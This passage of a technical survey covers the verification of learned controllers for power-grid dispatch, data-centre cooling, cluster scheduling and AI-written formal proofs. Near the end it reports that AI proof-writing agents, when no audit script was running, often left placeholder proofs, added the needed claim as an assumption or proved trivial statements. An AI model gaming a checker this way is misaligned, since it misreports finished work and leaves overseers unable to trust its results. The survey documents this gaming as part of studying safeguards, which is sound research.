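Setting b = 0 forces y to 0, and setting b = 1 forces y to equal z, so the constraints reproduce the unit exactly. The violation in the example has the same form, y = max(0, D/2 − 55), with l = −15 and r = 5. The maximum of y is 0 when b = 0 and 5 when b = 1, reached at D = 120. For a real dispatcher, the program contains these constraints for every unit, the permitted range of each demand, and the equations for the line flows.

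While it runs, the solver tracks the largest violation it has found and a proven upper bound on all violations. When the two are equal, that value is the exact worst-case violation. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid guarantee, though it may be far too high.

Venzke and colleagues let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On a 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation in each test case averaged 8 MW. The worst among 100,000 samples was 149 MW, and the proved worst case was 998 MW, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum load.

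Nellikkath and colleagues extended the method to larger grids. They used α,β-CROWN to tighten the bounds l and r for each neural-network unit, and a fast gradient search to find demands on which the network performs badly. Their networks clip each generator's output to its limits, so errors show up as a mismatch between total supply and total demand.

| Grid | Violation | Worst in the data | Worst case over the whole range | Source |
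| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 buses | Line overload | 0 MW | 0 MW | Venzke and colleagues |
| 118 buses | Generator limit | 149 MW | 998 MW | Venzke and colleagues |
| 300 buses | Generator limit | 475 MW | 3,659 MW | Venzke and colleagues |
| 300 buses | Supply mismatch | 6.2% of maximum load | 14.4% | Nellikkath and colleagues |
| 1,354 buses | Supply mismatch | 24.5% | 24.7% | Nellikkath and colleagues |
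| 2,869 buses | Supply mismatch | 11.9% | between 23.0% and 77.8% | Nellikkath and colleagues |

Sampling sometimes comes close to the worst case, as it did on the 1,354-bus grid, but only the proof could show this. On the 2,869-bus grid, the solver was still far from finding the exact worst case after five hours. This hardly matters, because a dispatcher that can miss demand by 23% is unusable on its own.

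The worst cases tend to lie at the edges of the demand range. When Venzke and colleagues cut 8 percentage points from each end, the worst violations on the three grids they examined fell to less than a fifth of their original size. An engineer can therefore get a better guarantee by training the network on a wider range than it will face in operation. The ranges are also pessimistic because they let each load vary independently. The worst case may combine full demand in one town with 60% in the next, although real loads tend to rise and fall together.

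### Checking one dispatch instead of all of them

An operator can check a proposed dispatch without a guarantee about every other dispatch the network might propose. The operator adds up the outputs, compares each with its limit, multiplies them by Φ and compares the resulting line flows with the line limits. This takes a tiny fraction of a second, whereas finding the cheapest dispatch requires a search. The check is the same however the dispatch was produced. In congestion control, a sender can't check its rate this way because it can't see the queues and competing traffic that determine whether the rate was a good one.

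Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, built a complete system on this idea. The system first repairs the proposal. In the example with a demand of 120 MW, clipping the outputs to their limits gives 55 and 60 MW, which is 5 MW short. The repair step moves every generator the same fraction of the way towards its maximum. Only the second generator has room left, 40 MW, so the fraction is 1/8 and its output rises to 65 MW.

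The repaired dispatch may still be needlessly expensive, and comparing it with the true optimum would require the slow solver. Klamkin and colleagues instead use duality, which gives a lower bound on the cost of every possible dispatch. Suppose that the generators can go down to zero and cost $20 and $30 per megawatt-hour. Then for any price λ, a dispatch that meets demand within the generator limits has an hourly cost of

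20p₁ + 30p₂ = λD + (20 − λ)p₁ + (30 − λ)p₂ ≥ λD − 55 max(0, λ − 20) − 100 max(0, λ − 30).

At a demand of 100 MW, the learned rule proposes 50 and 50, which costs $2,500 an hour. With λ = 30, the lower bound on cost is 3,000 − 550 = $2,450. The proposal respects every limit but may cost up to 2% too much. If the operator tolerates only 1%, the system discards the proposal and calls the conventional solver, which finds 55 and 45. At 120 MW, the repaired dispatch costs $3,050, which equals the bound, so no cheaper dispatch exists.

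A second neural network proposes λ and the corresponding prices for the lines. If its prices are poor, the bound is weak and the system calls the solver unnecessarily, but the bound is still valid. The guarantee therefore holds even if both networks are unreliable.

On a test grid with 9,241 buses, the two networks handled 240,000 cases in 0.64 seconds. The conventional solver needed 711 seconds, even assuming the work was divided perfectly among 24 processors. With a cost tolerance of 1%, the combined system was up to 925 times faster than the solver alone. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the speedup fell to about 82 times, because solving even one case in a hundred takes far longer than running the networks on all of them.

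The guarantee has two gaps. First, Klamkin and colleagues allow line overloads at a steep penalty, so a small overload could fit within the cost tolerance. The system already computes the line flows, so a strict operator could reject any overload separately. Second, the guarantee covers the quality of the answer but not how long it takes to compute. On an unusual day when most proposals fail the check, most of the speed advantage would disappear.

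Klamkin and colleagues argue that this kind of check makes it unnecessary to verify the network in advance, and that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic a test for adoption. Their argument seems right for the linear problem. Advance verification is still useful where no reliable repair or fallback exists, or where an engineer wants to know how much a repair might have to change, though that amount is also hard to compute. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* finds the largest necessary correction exactly for grids of 3 and 14 buses, but at 37 buses a gap of 55% remains between the largest correction found and the proved upper bound.

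### Why learn a problem that is already written down?

There is little reason to use a learned model for a single linear dispatch. The timings above imply that the conventional solver takes about 0.07 seconds per case on one processor, which is fast enough for a market that clears every few minutes.

Learning is worthwhile when someone has to solve many similar cases. The batch of 240,000 corresponds to one day of hourly decisions under 10,000 possible patterns of demand, the kind of simulation that operators use to estimate risk. A slightly suboptimal answer does little harm in such a study, although a systematic error could make the grid look safer than it is. A more cautious option is to start the conventional solver from the network's answer. This keeps all the solver's guarantees, but it made the solver only 2 to 25 times faster in earlier work that Klamkin and colleagues cite.

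The case for learning is stronger for the full alternating-current (AC) equations, which are slower to solve. Unfortunately, they are also harder to verify.

### Alternating current

In the AC equations, the power at a bus is a product of voltages and currents, and the operator must also keep every voltage within limits. The problem is no longer convex, so a solver can return a dispatch that is cheaper than similar ones but not the cheapest overall. Klamkin and colleagues' cost certificate extends to convex problems, so it does not cover this one.

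Verifiers can enclose a product between linear bounds, as they enclose a ReLU between two lines, but the bounds are tight only over narrow ranges. If two quantities each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the bounds place a product whose true value is 1 between 0.99 and 1.01. If the quantities range from 0.5 to 1.5, the bounds widen to 0.75 and 1.25.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, dealt with this by adding proved worst-case bounds to the training objective, much as Canopy did for congestion control. Training first narrows the ranges of voltages and currents, which tightens the bounds on their products. They compared two designs on grids of 57 to 793 buses. One network predicts generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow solver. This is 40 to 140 times faster than full optimisation. The other predicts the voltage at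 every bus, and simple algebra then gives all other quantities. This is 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than full optimisation.

Giraud and colleagues could bound violations of every type of limit only for the voltage network, because a verifier cannot follow the repeated steps of a power-flow solver. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that no line overload is possible. On the 793-bus grid, training with the bounds reduced the proved ceiling on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35, on a scale where normal voltage is about 1. The worst violation in their test data was 0.05, so the true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35. Grids normally keep voltages within several percent of 1, so the improved guarantee is still too weak to rely on. For most constraints, they proved a ceiling on the violation, not that the limit holds, although they say that they verified all operational constraints.

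The voltage network also doesn't balance supply and demand exactly. On the largest grid, its solutions missed the active power demand at individual loads by about 15% on average, compared with about 10% for the version trained without worst-case bounds.

Verifiers do much better over small ranges. Ladner and colleagues describe 69 competition questions, each about whether an AC dispatch network's violations stay within a tolerance under small changes to one demand pattern. The best tool proved 62 of these and refuted 6.

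Checking a single AC dispatch still takes fairly little computation. A power-flow solver computes the voltages and flows that the proposed settings would produce, and the operator compares them with the limits. Repairing a dispatch that fails is harder, because correcting one voltage can push another out of range. In *UNION* (2026), a learned dispatcher for grids whose layout changes, the repair procedure can end without a dispatch that meets all limits, because it also stops when it cannot improve further or runs out of iterations. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) avoids this by computing a second dispatch that lies safely inside the limits, then repeatedly halving the distance between it and the neural network's proposal to find a point that passes. This requires a rule that always produces a safe dispatch.

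### Failures, forecasts and the first few seconds

A dispatch that respects every limit can become unsafe when equipment fails. Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 60 MW, share a flow of 100 MW. If one trips, the other has to carry all 100 MW. Operators therefore usually require the grid to survive the loss of any single major component. In the linear model, each possible outage replaces Φ with a different table. A dispatch for the 9,241-bus grid, which has 16,049 lines, would need a separate check for each line outage, but these checks are still only multiplications. Verifying a neural network in advance takes more work. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) solves a separate optimisation problem for each line outage to certify its network.

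The worst-case proofs assume that the network receives the actual demand as input, but an operator often has to commit generators based on a forecast. A forecast error has the same effect as the gauge error in the tank example, and a guarantee that allows for it needs a bound on its size. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% of maximum load because the dispatch problem often had no solution above that level. When there is no solution, an operator would have to disconnect some customers. A network would still return a dispatch, which a check would reject, but the conventional solver could not find a valid one either.

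The equations also describe only a steady state. They do not determine whether the grid will settle into that state after a sudden disturbance or whether generators will lose synchronisation within seconds. Proving that the grid will settle requires a stability certificate, and existing methods for learning such certificates do not scale well. *Neural-Analytica Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) formally verifies its learned certificates for small grids but only tests them on samples for large ones.

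### What control rooms use today

Grid operation still relies on people and conventional software. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, describes operators who monitor thousands of readings, helped by automated systems that follow pre-programmed rules, such as switching on backup power when the voltage falls too far. Operators keep some power stations running below capacity as "spinning reserves" that can respond at once to a failure or a jump in demand. *E-Globe* (2026), a paper on verification methods, describes the adoption of neural networks in power grids as slow, and Klamkin and colleagues say the lack of worst-case guarantees has held back learned dispatchers. All results in this section come from benchmark grids.

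Dalrymple, who leads the British research programme *Safeguarded AI* at ARIA, argues that AI could reduce the waste from this caution if its actions came with proofs. Britain spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand, partly because operators do not know exactly how close they are to a blackout. But the spare capacity that goes unused on a normal day also covers equipment failures, forecast errors and disturbances. A dispatcher that ran the grid closer to its limits would use up some of that margin, so proving only that it stays within steady-state limits would not be enough to justify it.

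## Data-centre cooling: a learned controller inside engineered limits

The cooling plant of a large building is harder to predict than an electricity grid. Pumps send chilled water around the building to absorb heat, refrigeration machines called chillers cool it again, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Engineers can write a physics model of such a plant, but this takes a lot of work, and the plant changes as equipment gets dirty and sensors drift. Nobody has proved anything about the neural networks that now run some of these plants, so operators rely on written limits, a check on every action, and an engineered controller that can take over.

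### From recommendations to direct control

At first, the neural networks used for cooling Google's data centres only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained the networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. Some networks predicted the building's energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could check its recommendations against the operating limits. In a live test, cooling used 40% less energy.

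Operators had to carry out the recommendations themselves, and they told DeepMind that this took too much effort. By 2018 the system was acting directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it compared possible settings every five minutes, discarded those it was unsure about, and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use that met the operators' limits. The data centre's local control system checked that choice against its own limits before acting on it. Operators could switch from AI control to the site's ordinary automation rules at any time.

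Savings averaged about 30%, up from 12% at launch, even though Google had confined the system to a narrow range of settings. Both figures come from company announcements. The 30% is relative to the plant's earlier performance, so other changes at the site could have contributed. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

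### Trials against an engineered controller

The best evidence comes from *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which compared a learned controller with an engineered one at two commercial sites. One site was a university, and the other combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The engineered controller was a rule-based program from Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. It decided which equipment ran and gave each machine a setpoint, a target that a simpler local controller tracked. The learned controller, BCOOLER, took over most of those decisions.

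Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all of which satisfy 59 limits on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 measured quantities that also have limits, such as water temperature. For an upper limit u, a combination survives only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

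where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. The more the networks disagree, the further the prediction has to be from the limit. BCOOLER usually picks the surviving combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but 5% of the time it tries a promising one that it is less sure about, to collect more varied data.

BCOOLER can guarantee the 59 limits on settings, because checking them takes only arithmetic, but the 24 limits on measurements hold only if the networks predict correctly. BCOOLER also used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, because a chiller should not switch on or off more than once every two hours and a 15-minute forecast is too short for that decision.

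Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. Trane's rules had been tuned before the trial, so savings might be larger against a typical plant. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was near full capacity and there was little to optimise. BCOOLER broke the limits on measurements about as often as the engineered rules did. In some cases, the limits were too tight for either controller to meet.

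Other companies have since put learned controllers into operation. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that has set the airflow into data centres since 2021. It cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% in one pilot region. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) describes training a controller on a data centre's operating records, without a simulator, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* puts the savings in production at 14 to 21%. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports that the two Japanese companies announced a trial starting in July 2026.

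Most data centres still use conventional controllers that people tune by hand and run cautiously, and *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as being at an early stage.

### An untrusted controller with a trusted fallback

Engineers had a general design for this situation, the Simplex architecture, long before neural networks were common in control. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple trusted controller, a run-time monitor, and a rule for switching between the two controllers.

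In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program but cannot verify a fast one. They can let the fast program reorder the list but not add or delete items, then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combined system always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is.

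Checking a control command is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Sha argues that the command doesn't have to be right, provided it leaves the plant in a state that the simple controller can still handle. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight-control software is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the 747 laws can manage.

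In a related design called shielding, the monitor replaces individual actions and leaves the learned controller in charge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds the shield automatically from a formal specification and an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adds that a shield should intervene only when the system would otherwise be certain to violate the specification, now or later. Including later violations makes it difficult to determine when the shield should intervene.

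### Switching while the fallback can still recover

Suppose chilled water must never exceed 45°F, a limit used in one of Luo and colleagues' trials. The fallback starts a spare chiller, which has no effect for ten minutes, or two five-minute steps. The water can warm by up to 1°F per step during that time, and then it cools.

A monitor that starts the fallback only when the water reaches 45°F acts too late, because the temperature could reach 47°F before the spare chiller helps. The fallback has to start at 43°F or below. Its recoverable region is the set of states from which it can still keep the plant safe.

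The monitor also has to check how warm the water could be one step later, because each action lasts a full step. If the water is at 42.5°F and the learned controller proposes an action that could warm it to 43.5°F, which is outside the region, the monitor rejects the action and starts the fallback immediately. The water then peaks at 44.5°F at most. If the action had gone ahead and the fallback had started one step later, the peak could have been 45.5°F.

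In general, the monitor should approve an action only if the highest temperature it could produce by the end of the step, judged from the sensor reading, is at most

L − kr − e.

Here L is the limit, k is the fallback's delay in steps, r is the most the water can warm in one step, and e is the most the sensor can read below the true temperature. A sensor error of 0.5°F lowers the threshold from 43 to 42.5°F.

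This margin increases energy use, because colder water takes more work to produce and BCOOLER sometimes saved energy by running up to the 45°F limit. A faster fallback would allow a smaller margin. With a spare chiller that responded within one step, the threshold could rise to 44°F, though keeping the chiller ready might use up some of the savings.

The published descriptions of the cooling systems do not include a switch of this kind. In Google's data centres, the system fails over automatically after violating the safety limits. In Luo and colleagues' trials, control returned to Trane's rules after a violation exceeded the tolerable amount, or when BCOOLER found no permitted settings. BCOOLER forecast temperatures, but its networks learned from ordinary operation, so they did not estimate whether Trane's rules could recover from a given state. Omitting such a switch is reasonable for an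 office building, where slightly warm water for a few minutes does little harm, but it would not be reasonable for a vehicle.

### Fallback controllers for vehicles

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) derives the switching rule for a small simulated rover. The rover's fallback begins by braking as hard as possible. From speed v with maximum deceleration a, the stopping distance is v²/(2a), which is 0.2 metres at the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The rover must also stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the designers add 0.01 metres for gaps between its distance sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore takes over if the next action would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle.

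Frequent switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. If it returned at 0.42 metres, the two controllers might alternate at every other step. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a minimum waiting time for a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its path.

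An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) describe a fallback controller built from formally verified conditions that takes over when only a particular action can still prevent a collision. They were applying the approach to a watchdog that keeps experimental autonomous aircraft inside a test range. Such a watchdog must command a turn well before the boundary, for the same reason that the spare chiller must start at 43°F. Monitors for road vehicles use similar logic but depend on perception to measure distances.

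### When reality departs from the model

The 43°F threshold depends on the assumption that water warms by at most 1°F per step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) proposes Justified Speculative Control, which monitors the model as well as the controller.

The method starts with a verified model that permits several actions in each state. For example, when one car follows another, the follower may always let the gap grow, but it may close the gap only if it could still avoid a collision afterwards. The proof shows that every permitted action is safe but not which is best, so the learner chooses among them.

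From the proof, a theorem prover derives two formulas that are quick to evaluate while the system runs:

- The controller monitor CM(s, a) is true if the model permits action a in state s.
- The model monitor MM(s, a, s') is true if the model allows action a to change state s into the observed state s'.

If the model monitor was true for the last step, the learner must choose an action that passes the controller monitor. Otherwise it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer proved that if the real environment always behaves as the model allows, the system never reaches an unsafe state, even while learning.

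For the cooling plant, the model monitor would be false if the water warmed by 1.6°F in one step. The 43°F threshold would then guarantee nothing, which is the justification for letting the learner depart from it. This justification is only partly convincing, because it gives no reason to think that the learner's choice would be safer than the permitted actions. Starting every spare chiller and calling an operator would seem wiser. The model monitor also detects a discrepancy only after it has occurred, which may be too late.

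Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controllers from 12,848 starting positions.

| Training method | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitored controller never crashed, as the theorem guarantees, but it fell too far behind in 96% of cases. Fulton and Platzer write that their method falls behind less often than ordinary learning, but these numbers contradict that claim. The learning algorithm was very simple, so a better one might do much better within the same limits.

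They also broke the model's assumptions by suddenly moving the cars closer together in 5% of steps. The monitored controller then crashed from 5 starting positions, compared with 10,561 for ordinary learning. When they did this in half of all steps, rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model describes reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

### Limits, sensors and plants without a safe state

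Engineers who use a monitor don't have to specify the neural network, but they still need a specification for the monitor. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable but struggled to list every rule in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted settings. Others ruled out actions that were routine under Trane's rules. Such problems quickly expose limits that are too strict, but not limits that are missing.

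The monitor also needs correct measurements. In one of the trials, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main water pipe. BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which produced 45°F water by the main sensor. This was within the limit, but it was safe only if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the water would have been at 47°F, and a monitor using the same sensor would not have detected the error.

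A breakdown can also invalidate the fallback, because physical failures can change how a plant behaves, and a Simplex design made for the intact plant may then no longer work (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, *RSimplex*). If a pump fault doubled the spare chiller's delay to four steps, the threshold would have to drop to 41°F.

Some plants have no fallback that is safe from every state. Phan and colleagues also studied an insulin pump, where the fallback can only stop the pump and cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. Safety therefore depends on rejecting an excessive dose before the pump delivers it, which requires a good model of the patient. Data-centre cooling is an easier case because the fallback is the kind of controller that would otherwise run the plant.

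### Training the controller to need fewer interventions

A monitor that intervenes constantly removes the benefit of a learned controller. Kouskoulas and colleagues warn that the two controllers can interfere with each other so much that the vehicle makes little progress towards its goal. This led them to work on proofs that cover the network itself.

Training can make interventions rarer. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch suggests adding the monitor's safety margin to the reward, much as Canopy did with its verifier's bounds. In the cooling example, the margin would be 43°F minus the highest temperature an action could produce by the end of the step. An action that could lead to 43.5°F scores −0.5, so the learner can learn to avoid it without overheating anything.

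Whether a network learns to avoid unsafe actions can depend heavily on how training treats the actions its monitor rejects. Phan and colleagues compared two training methods on a simulated pendulum that the controller had to balance. In the first, the monitor replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and the network learned only from the replacement, so it was never trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. When tested without a monitor, this network proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. In the second, the network received a large penalty for each unrecoverable action it proposed, and after training it proposed none in 1,000 runs.

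The same approach works after deployment. Phan and colleagues retrained the rover's network whenever the fallback was in control. Out of 1,000 runs, the number in which the network alone would have triggered the fallback fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Retraining does not invalidate the safety argument, because that argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback.

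Shaping the reward is a poor substitute for checking a controller's actions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling controller that first learned by imitation and then had its unsafe actions corrected during operation. It had far fewer temperature violations than a controller trained with reward shaping and still saved substantial power.

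## Cluster scheduling: AI that writes the controller as code

An AI system can search for a short program that people can read, which is a third option besides training a network or writing a rule by hand. Machine search finds the rule, as with a learned controller, but engineers can check it in the same ways as an engineered one.

The best-known case is a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job requests some processor (CPU) capacity and some memory. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job, so any CPUs it still has free are stranded. Borg finds the machines with room for a job, scores them and, subject to some other objectives, picks the one with the highest score.

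### The rule and the search that found it

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found a new scoring function for this ranking, and the 2025 paper *AlphaEvolve* prints it in full. If c is the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory, the score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two have a minimum sum of 2, when c = m, so they favour machines on which the job uses up CPU and memory in equal proportion. For a job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, three machines might compare as follows.

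| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| B | 20 CPUs, 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 | 18 CPUs, 2 GB |
| C | 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 6 CPUs, 24 GB |

Machine B scores worst because the job would leave it with 18 free CPUs but hardly any memory. Machine C scores better than A because it is emptier. Best Fit, a standard engineered rule that always fills the tightest space, would rank A above C.

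The search started from the function Google was already using. A large language model proposed changes to the code, a simulator scored each candidate on past snapshots of Google's workloads and capacity, and AlphaEvolve fed good candidates back to the model to modify further. Engineers then tested the best candidate on recent workloads not used in the search and rolled it out to every cluster. Measurements after the rollout showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

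The 0.7% is hard to judge because Google has not published how much a perfect rule would recover. Simpler versions of the problem have such a reference point. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), for example, scores one-dimensional bin-packing programs by comparing the number of bins they use with a lower bound on the number any packing needs. Much of the waste in clusters is also outside the rule's control, because the rule takes users' resource requests as given. Users overestimate what their jobs require in over 90% of cases, according to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025).

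### Why code instead of a network

Google's engineers preferred this program to a deep reinforcement learning policy because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the comparison, but the formula is fairly easy to read.

Zangooei and colleagues asked monotonicity questions about Pensieve, and a similar question here is whether more free CPU always improves a machine's score. Answering it for a neural network takes a verifier, but calculus is enough for this formula. For a fixed m, the score is highest at c = m/√(1 + m), which is about 0.6 when m = 0.8. Among machines with 10 GB free, the job in the table would therefore go to one with about 3.4 free CPUs. Any more would lower the score, so the requirement is false, and it should be, because the extra CPUs would be stranded. An engineer can also see that the formula divides by zero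 if a job requests no CPU or no memory, a case that the surrounding software has to handle.

The *AlphaEvolve* paper calls the scheduling decisions "effectively correct by construction" because the function only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. This guarantee comes from Borg's check, so it would also hold if a neural network ranked the machines. The check rules out DeepRM's mistake of trying to start jobs on a full cluster. The evidence for the recovered capacity, by contrast, comes entirely from simulation and measurement.

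Google has since used AlphaEvolve for similar rules. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports new policies for deciding what to keep in a cache, found in two days when earlier efforts had taken months, and a change to the Spanner database that cut unnecessary writes to storage by 20%. A poor rule in either place makes the system slower or more wasteful, which a test can measure. AlphaEvolve only works on problems where success can be evaluated automatically (AIwire, 2025).

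### Control rules with proofs

A good average score is not enough where a single bad action can do damage. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, have a language model propose a control rule together with a certificate, a formula from which safety or stability follows. One of their plants has two state variables, which change at the rates

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀,

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

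The specification has three parts. The state starts within 0.6 of the origin, it must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2), and the controls u₀ and u₁ must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed

u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), W = 1 − x₁² − x₂².

W is the certificate. It is positive inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and zero on the circle, and the claim is that the state never leaves that circle. Three of the four conditions are easy to check: the controls never exceed 1/2 in size, the starting region lies inside the circle, and the forbidden region lies outside it. The fourth is that W increases whenever the state is on the circle, so that the plant always moves back inside. Its rate of increase there is

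2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1. Neither denominator exceeds 2, so the first two terms add up to at least 1. |x₁x₂| is at most 1/2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. W therefore increases at a rate of at least 0.3, and the disc is an invariant.

SMT solvers confirmed the first three conditions, but the cosine in the fourth kept them from confirming it within the 30-second limit. A language model then wrote a proof in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The first two attempts failed on technical errors, and the kernel accepted the third.

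Cao and colleagues verified 81 of 105 problems this way, though some of these have no controller and require only a certificate. SMT solvers alone would have left 22 of the 81 certificates unresolved.

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) attempted five harder problems, including train braking and the coolant system of a nuclear plant. The theorem prover's existing automation could solve none of them. When GPT-5 proposed the proof steps, the prover verified all five within a limit of eight runs and $24 of model calls. A human expert had needed three days for the coolant proof.

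For four of the five, their system also produced a control envelope, a formula for the set of actions that are safe in each state. Fulton and Platzer's run-time monitor needs this kind of formula, so AI-written proofs could also help guard a neural network that nobody can verify directly.

### Systems code with proofs

The largest results so far concern software without a physical plant. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents seven specifications for distributed databases. Each specification states what a client may observe when several computers hold copies of the data and messages arrive in any order. The agents wrote the code and its proof together in small pieces, and the proof assistant Rocq checked each piece. The agents completed all seven, and each took an average of 6.9 hours and cost an average of $106. Comparable proofs by hand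 had taken 9 to 12 months.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to help verify xv6, an existing operating-system kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. Their main theorem covers everything from the processor's handling of memory to the text on the screen. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a list of permitted errors.

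This is a safety property, and a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the kernel to confirm that it does print. The kernel also shares processor time among programs, but the proof does not yet show that every program keeps making progress. A scheduler that ignored one program forever would therefore not violate the theorem.

### ARIA's thesis

These projects all divide the work as ARIA set out in its May 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme. AI does the hard search for a proof, and a small, trusted program checks the result. The AI can be unreliable because the checker rejects wrong proofs. People still have to trust the specification and the assumptions about the environment, so ARIA calls for tools that help people write and audit them. ARIA applies the same idea to neural certificates, trained networks that serve the purpose of W above.

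In practice, the trusted part has to be somewhat larger than the checker. Rocq accepts files with placeholders for missing proofs, and an agent can also add the claim it needs as an assumption or prove something trivial. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the script that audits for these, only 7 of 21 runs ended in a genuine proof. Nine contained placeholders or added assumptions, and five proved only trivial statements. With the script, 20 of 21 were genuine. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), whose agents write proofs about whether real-time tasks meet their deadlines, runs a similar audit in a separate process that the agents cannot influence. Nobody has formally verified the audit itself.

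The programme's original 2024 thesis was more ambitious about AI policy. ARIA wanted to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gave balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials as examples.

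General-purpose AI improved faster than ARIA had expected, so ARIA cancelled the plan to train specialised models and moved the £18 million for that work into tools that any AI system can use. ARIA also came to think that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers was less likely, and turned to making society more resilient instead.

ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its first focus. It is now funding eight projects in that area with £22 million. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

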